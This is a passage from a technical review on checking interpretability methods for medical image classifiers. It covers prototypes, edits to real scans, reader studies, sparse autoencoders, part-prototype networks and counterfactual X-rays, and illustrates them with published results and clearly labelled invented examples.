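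The proof covers neural networks in general. Knowing exactly which images give the highest and lowest activations cannot guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. A guarantee requires strong extra knowledge, for example that the activation changes very slowly as the image changes. The proof concerns only guarantees, so it is compatible with the finding that prototypes help people guess better than chance.

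Someone with access to a network can also alter its prototypes without a matching change in its ordinary behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using prototypes to explore a network, but not to confirm a claim about it.

### Change the feature in real images

A researcher can test a claim by editing the suspected feature in real scans and measuring the network's output. If the network seems to rely on a tube, the researcher removes tubes from X-rays that contain one and adds them to X-rays that don't. Each edit needs a control, such as repainting a strip of the same size elsewhere in the chest, because the editing itself may affect the output. The test supports the claim if editing the feature changes the output clearly more than the control does.

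This test is necessary even when a prototype is easy to read. Casper and colleagues warn that a synthesised image may look like a familiar object but influence the network through a pattern that people don't notice.

People cannot reliably use prototypes to predict how editing an image will change a channel's activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed 323 online participants two copies of a photograph with different squares covered, and asked which copy would activate a channel more. Participants were right 60% of the time without any examples and about 67% of the time with prototypes. They did about as well with real or blurred photographs as with prototypes. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63%.

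A heat map is not a substitute either. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network trained with a marker as a shortcut. Its performance collapsed when the marker was removed. Grad-CAM highlighted the marker in every marked image, but it also highlighted the same place in 92% of images without one, where a doctor would see nothing in the highlighted area.

### Run a blinded reader study

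A reader study is worth its cost if doctors are going to use the prototypes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

In the 2021 experiment with covered photographs, this difference is 0.67 − 0.60 = 0.07. But real images gave nearly the same benefit, so the prototypes added little that a doctor couldn't get from looking at scans. Detecting this required a group that saw real images.

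A study of a pneumonia classifier could split radiologists into three groups: one sees prototypes, one sees real X-rays and one sees no examples. Everyone would then predict which of two new X-rays the classifier scores higher for pneumonia. The prototypes pass if the radiologists who saw them are right more often than those who saw no examples, and at least as often as those who saw real X-rays.

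The new X-rays should include ordinary ones. Most of these experiments used the photographs that activated a unit most and least. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used slightly less extreme photographs for two networks, people who had seen prototypes did little better than guessing.

Readers should also describe each prototype in their own words before they learn its class. Görgün and colleagues note that the class name reveals what the picture is meant to show. Researchers can measure how well the readers' descriptions agree. In their study of tissue slides, Gustav and colleagues treat such agreement as a measure of consistent interpretation, not as validation of the model.

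Borowski and colleagues found that people with experience of neural networks did no better than others, so a study of photographs can use ordinary volunteers. That result doesn't extend to X-rays, which people need medical training to read.

The latest results are encouraging but incomplete. In a 2025 test with covered photographs, Görgün and colleagues report that 42 people answered correctly 95% of the time for neurons inside the network with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. But people scored only about 67% with Fourier prototypes in 2021, so the newer questions were probably much easier. The 2025 study reports no results for real photographs.

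### A tube in the pneumonia prototype

Suppose a prototype for "pneumonia" contains two thin parallel lines down the middle of the image. An engineer thinks they look like a breathing tube, which would be a shortcut feature. The results below are invented.

| Check | Result | What it tells the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Other seeds and settings | The lines return in 9 of 10 runs and are absent from other classes' prototypes | They are unlikely to be an accident of one run |
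| Planted sign | 6 of 8 readers find a planted ring | These settings can show a small, bright shape |
| Top real images | 31 of the 50 highest-scoring X-rays contain a tube, compared with 6 of 50 random pneumonia X-rays | Tubes accompany high scores, perhaps only because patients with tubes have worse pneumonia |
| Internal activations | The score is near 0 in the middle layers and 0.6 near the end | The prototype is a poor guide to how the network processes real X-rays |
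| Edited X-rays | Removing tubes lowers the average pneumonia probability from 81% to 58%, and the control edit lowers it to 80% | The network uses tubes in real X-rays |
| Blinded readers | 3 of 8 radiologists describe a tube | The prototype is a poor way to explain the problem to doctors |

Removing the tubes from the X-rays changed the score more than the control edit did, so the engineer's claim holds even though the prototype failed two of the other checks. If it had not, the engineer would have had to drop the claim, however much the lines in the prototype looked like tubes.

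The validation report can include the results of the edits, the number of X-rays, the control, and the fact that a prototype prompted the test. It should also give the network's accuracy for patients without tubes, because that shows how much the shortcut matters in practice. It should not claim that the network recognises pneumonia by the tube alone, because the average probability was still 58% after the tubes were removed.

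Without the edits, the evidence would show only that pneumonia prototypes repeatedly contained a tube-like structure, and the structure's effect on patients' scores would be unknown. If the prototype had contained no tube, that would not show that the network ignores tubes.

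## What to do when a prototype cannot be read

If a prototype is still unreadable after the researcher changes the settings and the image prior, another method may answer their question. The right method depends on the question and the resources available.

| Question | Method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which features does this unit mix? | Sparse autoencoder | The network's activations on many scans |
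| Does the class cover several signs? | Several prototypes per class | The network's weights |
| Which known sign does this unit detect? | Experts name it from real scans | Activations, scans and experts' time |
| Which examples does a score rest on? | Part-prototype network | Training a new classifier |
| What would change this patient's result? | Altered versions of the scan | An image generator |

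### Separating mixed features

If superposition has packed several features into one unit, a sparse autoencoder may be able to pull them apart. Nakka (2025), in *Mammo-SAE*, uses the plainest version. Let x be the list of activations at one place in the image. The autoencoder turns x into a longer list z, then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(W₁x) and x̂ = W₂z

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ to minimise

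L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is small if the rebuilt activations are accurate. The second is small if few features are active, and λ sets its weight.

In the two-neuron example of superposition, haze was (1, 0), a wire was (0, 1) and a rib edge was (0.7, 0.7). An autoencoder with three features can rebuild the rib edge by activating haze and wire at 0.7 each, for a penalty of 1.4λ, or by activating a separate rib-edge feature at 1, for a penalty of λ. Training therefore favours the separate feature. But faint haze and a faint wire together give the same activations as a rib edge, so they will activate this feature too. This is a problem for signs of disease because they often occur together.

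To visualise a feature, the program freezes both networks and optimises an image to maximise one of the numbers in z.

Park and colleagues did this in June 2026 with their network for healthy and Parkinson's neurons. They trained autoencoders on the activations of 512 channels at each point of a 64 by 64 grid. Their version is "gated", which means that it decides separately whether a feature is on and how strong it is. The loss has three terms:

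L = L_reconstruction + λ L_sparsity + 0.03 L_auxiliary

The sparsity term acts only on the on/off decision, so it doesn't weaken the features that stay on. The auxiliary term trains features that are currently off, so fewer stay off permanently.

| Features | λ | Features ever active | Active at one place | Variation unexplained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 800 | 1,021 | 2.7 | 73% | 88.5% |
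| 2,048 | 800 | 2,035 | 4.2 | 53% | 89.6% |
| 4,096 | 800 | 3,970 | 7.6 | 40% | 89.5–89.9% |
| 8,192 | 800 | 3,733 | 9.8 | 30% | 89.9% |
| 4,096 | 200 | 3,850 | 13.2 | 24% | 89.5% |
| 4,096 | 3,200 | 3,866 | 2.9 | 72% | 88.2% |

The original channels gave 90.3%. Doubling the number of features from 4,096 to 8,192 did not produce more working features, because over half of the 8,192 were never active.

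Accuracy barely changes down the table. However, the figures come from new classifiers that Park and colleagues trained on the features, so they don't show that the original network uses these features.

To make the pictures, Park and colleagues used the version in the last row, whose features overlap least. They optimised waves instead of pixels for 2,048 steps, with random shifts, rotations of up to 15 degrees and small changes in size. Gradient ascent cannot work through the gate, which is either on or off and so has a slope of zero, so they replaced it with a smooth curve during the optimisation. They also tried 48 combinations of random seed, smoothness and amount of shifting.

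Park and colleagues themselves judged that the resulting pictures matched cell structures. Their images also make this unusually easy because each colour channel shows one fluorescent marker, with mitochondria in red, lysosomes in green and nuclei in blue. A red ring around a blue disc is therefore easy to recognise as mitochondria around a nucleus. A penalty on bright pixels also pushed the backgrounds towards black, as in real fluorescence images. The study shows that activation maximisation works on separated features, but a chest X-ray, which has no colour code, would be a much harder test.

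### Sparse autoencoders on scans

In radiology, researchers have mostly tested whether autoencoder features preserve a model's performance and match known signs. Nakka's autoencoder expands 2,048 activations into 16,384 features in Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms and their reports. The test images came from a collection of about 20,000 mammograms.

Nakka put the rebuilt activations back into the model, which is a stricter check than training a new classifier. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) fell by less than 2%. In several cases, keeping only about ten features per class nearly restored the original performance, and removing more than ten made performance drop sharply.

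It is less clear what those features detect, and a few selected pictures can give the wrong impression. In Nakka's example pictures, seven of the top ten features for suspicious calcifications responded strongly inside the area that experts had marked, while the features for masses matched the marked areas poorly. But when Nakka scored each feature's location across the dataset, the mass features did better. The top four scored between 0.29 and 0.32, while the top four calcification features scored 0.26, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01.

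One feature responded to the background of the mammogram, whether or not there were calcifications. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model partly relies on irrelevant features. However, a feature that is equally active in mammograms with and without calcifications may add the same amount to every score and so have no effect on which patients score higher. Removing that feature and measuring the AUC again would show whether it affects the ranking.

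Other recent work covers more types of scan:

- *Mammo-FM* (2025) also expands 2,048 activations to 16,384 features, at each point of a 48 by 29 grid on a mammogram. Classification and detection stayed nearly as good.
- Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, studied a chest X-ray model. By their automatic measures, the separated features were more specific than the original ones. A medical AI model called MedGemma named them.
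- Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used CT and MRI slices. Ten features were enough to recover up to 87.8% of the original performance. Language models named these features too.

Automatic naming makes it practical to label thousands of features, but a language model can give a plausible medical name to a feature that responds to the grain in a scanner's images. A radiologist should check at least the features that most affect a prediction.

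### Showing several signs of one disease

When a class output rightly responds to several signs, a researcher can optimise several images together and penalise them for being alike. With two images, the objective is

a(x₁) + a(x₂) − μ S(x₁, x₂)

where S measures how similar the images are and μ (mu) sets how hard the program pushes them apart. S should compare the network's activations instead of the pixels. Otherwise, the program could satisfy it by moving the same shadow to another part of the lung.

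The earlier pneumonia example, reduced to two signs, a cloudy patch (A) and fluid (B), shows what the penalty does. Each image again loses half its squared length. S is 1 if both images have the same mix of signs and 0 if they share none.

Suppose first that the network uses whichever sign is stronger, so the logit is max(2A, 2B). Two images of the same sign score 4 − μ in total, and one image of each scores 4, so even a tiny μ favours showing both signs.

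If the network adds the signs instead, the logit is 2A + 2B, so an image with both signs scores 4 and an image with only one scores 2. Two identical images with both signs score 8 − μ, compared with 4 for a pair that shows one sign each. The identical pair therefore scores higher when μ = 3, by 5 to 4, but lower when μ = 5, by 3 to 4. In the second case, the program separates two signs that the network combines.

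A strong penalty can give the same tidy pair of images for two networks that work differently. It is safer to start with a small μ and raise it gradually, recording the value at which the images separate. The researcher can also check the logits of images that contain both signs.

If both starting images contain more patch than fluid, the program may never find the fluid, so starting from Nguyen and colleagues' group averages is safer.

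*Human-aligned Deep Learning* suggests the simpler approach of using random variation between runs to reveal different aspects of a class. Its evidence comes from photographs.

Neither approach indicates how many images to generate. If a disease has two signs and the program must produce five different images, at least three will contain variations, mixtures or artefacts. Making the prototypes differ also does not make an unreadable texture readable. It is most useful when a single prototype seems to contain overlapping, recognisable parts.

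### Naming a unit from real scans

Experts who can't read a unit's prototype may still recognise what the unit responds to in real scans. *DeepMiner* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) tried this on a network that classified mammogram patches as normal, benign or malignant.

The network's last convolutional layer had 2,048 channels, too many for experts to inspect. Wu and colleagues therefore measured each channel's influence on a decision by multiplying its highest activation in the image by its weight for the class. A channel with an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.4 has an influence of 2, while one with an activation of 8 and a weight of 0.1 has an influence of 0.8. They selected the 20 channels that were most often influential for each class, 60 in all.

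A radiologist and a medical physicist then looked at dozens of the patches that activated each channel most, and could see where in the full mammogram each patch came from. For 45 of the 60 channels, at least one of them could name what the channel detected. These features included the edge of a well-defined mass, spikes radiating from a mass, and calcified blood vessels, none of which were in the training labels.

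The names also helped explain why the network had mislabelled a benign mass as malignant. The most influential channel was one the experts had associated with calcified vessels, a harmless finding, in the same place.

The figure of 45 counts a channel as named even if only one expert could name it, so agreement between the two experts may have been much lower. The 60 selected channels also leave part of the network's behaviour unexplained. They made up 76% of the eight most influential channels per image for the malignant class but only 59% for the normal class. As usual with real scans, a channel may also be responding to something that merely accompanies the sign the experts noticed.

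Experts can name the features of a sparse autoencoder in the same way. In the blinded *Histoscope* study of bowel tissue, two pathologists confirmed all 50 features that the software had classed as showing a single thing.

### Starting from the experts' signs

In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) start with signs that pathologists have outlined and train features to match them, rather than training features first and interpreting them afterwards. Gleason grading sorts prostate cancer into patterns 3, 4 and 5 by the shape of its glands, with pattern 5 the most aggressive.

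They first trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on 4,048 biopsy slides, then continued training it on 812 small tissue samples. Three pathologists had outlined the signs they saw on each sample. A penalty limited how many features each sign could use. In the end, 69 features were named after one or more of six signs.

The table shows how well the summed features located each sign on samples from groups of pathologists whose outlines the training had not used.

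| Sign | Features | AUC | Range over seven training runs | Features that match this sign best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cords of cells | 15 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 14 of 15 |
| Solid groups of cells | 12 | 0.94 | 0.94–0.95 | 3 of 12 |
| Well-formed glands | 16 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 16 of 16 |
| Cribriform (sieve-like) glands | 24 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 20 of 24 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 17 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 10 of 17 |
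| Comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside tumour) | 5 | 0.72 | 0.72–0.86 | 1 of 5 |

The stability matters because autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features if they start from different random values. Three of the seven runs used autoencoders trained separately from the start, and the AUC was still nearly the same for five of the six signs.

The last column shows that the method did not separate all the signs. Solid groups and comedonecrosis share most of their features with cords because these signs often occur together in the pathologists' outlines. A prototype of one of those shared features might therefore still mix several signs.

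Zafeiriou and colleagues also tested whether the named features affect the grade. They set the features for one pattern at a time to zero before the activations reached the grading network. This removed 98% of the network's pattern 3 labels, 49% of its pattern 4 labels and 90% of its pattern 5 labels. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features for each pattern, matching the named set in size and roughly in activity. No random set reduced the labels by more than 15%.

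This is much stronger evidence than a name alone. But half of the pattern 4 labels remained, so the grading network must also use features that nobody has named. The experts' outlines also helped shape the features, so the method is better for building a new system around known signs than for finding out what an existing classifier has learned by itself.

### Building the reasons into the classifier

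A part-prototype network avoids the problem of reading synthesised images, because its stored parts come from real scans. De Santi, Piparo and colleagues (2024), in *Part-Prototype Models in Medical Imaging*, describe how the original version, ProtoPNet, learns them:

1. The network trains its filters and stored parts together. It pulls patches of each image towards parts of the same class and pushes them away from parts of other classes.
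2. It replaces each stored part with the most similar patch from a real training image of that class.
3. It adjusts how much each part counts towards each class.

If d is the squared distance between the activations of a stored part and those of a patch in a new scan, their similarity is

s = log[(d + 1)/(d + ε)]

where ε (epsilon) is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A distance of 0.15 gives a similarity of about 2.0, a distance of 1 gives 0.7, and a distance of 9 gives 0.1. Only close matches therefore count for much, and only the best match for each part contributes to the class score.

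In *On the Applicability of Prototypical Part Learning in Medical Images* (2022), Carloni, Berti and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on breast masses. They trained it on 1,056 cropped mammograms, half benign and half malignant, and tested it on another 262. For comparison, they also trained ResNet18, the ordinary network their ProtoPNet was based on.

| Measure | ProtoPNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.5% | 65.4% |
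| Malignant masses found | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Malignant predictions that were correct | 65.8% | 66.7% |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The built-in explanations did not reduce accuracy here, but the gap in accuracy between the networks is only about eight test images. Other researchers had reached 72% and 78% accuracy with ResNet18 on similar data, so the comparison network was not especially strong.

A radiologist with 16 years' experience rated the results, using 30 of the test images for the second and third tasks:

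- The radiologist considered about 88% of the malignant parts specific enough to their class, but only 50% of the benign ones.
- In 20 of the 30 images, the patch that the network had matched was clinically similar to the stored part.
- The explanations were convincing for 89% of the masses that the network called malignant and 50% of those it called benign.

Carloni and colleagues suggest that malignant masses are easier to explain because one suspicious edge is enough to justify further tests. A radiologist has to compare two views of the breast to call a mass benign, but the network processes only one crop at a time.

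The radiologist found the explanations intuitive and was very satisfied with them overall, but satisfaction isn't a good measure of whether a classifier is right. Across the test set, about a third of the masses that the network classified as malignant were benign, yet the radiologist found 89% of the explanations for predictions of malignancy convincing. Unless the 30 images were unusually easy, some of the convincing explanations must have been for wrong predictions.

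The matches are also imprecise. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Prototype Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) compared stored parts with boxes physicians had drawn on mammograms and on images of bowel polyps. The average overlap (the shared area divided by the total area) was 0.25. Two boxes of equal size with this overlap share 40% of their area. The standard deviation was 0.29, larger than the average, so many parts must have missed the physicians' boxes almost completely while others matched well.

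### Tying the stored parts to named signs

A stored patch shows where the network found a match, but not whether the brightness, texture or edge was similar. Some researchers address this by linking each stored patch to a sign.

*Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version for breast masses. The network first scores the edge of a mass for each of three types (smooth, blurred or spiky), then uses those scores to predict cancer. Its final version has 11 stored parts, three or four for each type of edge. A radiologist marked the relevant edges on only 30 training images, and a penalty discouraged the network from finding matches elsewhere.

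The design works only for signs chosen in advance. Barnett and colleagues left out masses partly hidden by other tissue and masses with small lobes along the edge, which together made up 620 of their 1,136 images.

*Proto-Caps* (Gallée, 2025) extends the idea to lung nodules on CT scans. The network scores eight features that radiologists use, such as roundness, edge sharpness and spikiness. For each feature it shows the most similar stored example, so a reader can compare the patient's nodule with a real one of similar roundness. Gallée reports better performance than existing explainable methods.

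Proto-Caps also handled chest X-rays, but there it had to decide whether any of 13 findings was present, which follows almost automatically once the network has scored each finding. A harder test would be a diagnosis that doctors have to infer from several findings.

All part-prototype networks are new classifiers that explain their own decisions. A hospital that cannot read the prototypes from its current classifier would have to replace that classifier to get these explanations.

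### Seeing what would change one patient's result

When the question is about a particular patient, an image generator can alter the patient's scan until the classifier's score changes, as Katzmann and colleagues did to make their heat maps. Showing the original and altered scans side by side is more useful to a radiologist, because the anatomy stays in place and the change is visible.

Suppose a patient's pneumonia score is 81%. In the altered X-ray it is 30%, a breathing tube has disappeared and a hazy area has become lighter. The generator may have changed both only because patients without tubes tend to have clearer lungs. The researcher can find out by making one change at a time:

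| X-ray | Pneumonia score |
|---|---|
| Original | 81% |
| Tube removed | 60% |
| Haze lightened | 50% |
| Both changes | 30% |

In this invented case, the classifier uses both. If removing only the tube had left the score at 81%, the tube would have been a side effect of the generator.

Changes to a whole tissue slide are harder to describe because thousands of patches may each change slightly. *SCALE* (2026) works towards such explanations for cancer slides and combines them with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the 1,536 numbers for each patch as 12,288 features. *SCALE* treats each feature as a possible sign. If pathologists can name the features, a list of those that changed could be easier to discuss than many small differences across a slide.

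An altered scan is also easy to misread as a medical prediction. It shows what would lower the classifier's score, which may differ from how the patient's lungs would look after recovery. To test whether altered scans help, researchers could show radiologists pairs of original and altered scans in random order, along with control pairs in which the generator processed the scan without trying to change the score. The radiologists would describe any differences and predict which scan the classifier scores higher. If they do no better than guessing, the altered scans are no easier to read than the prototype.
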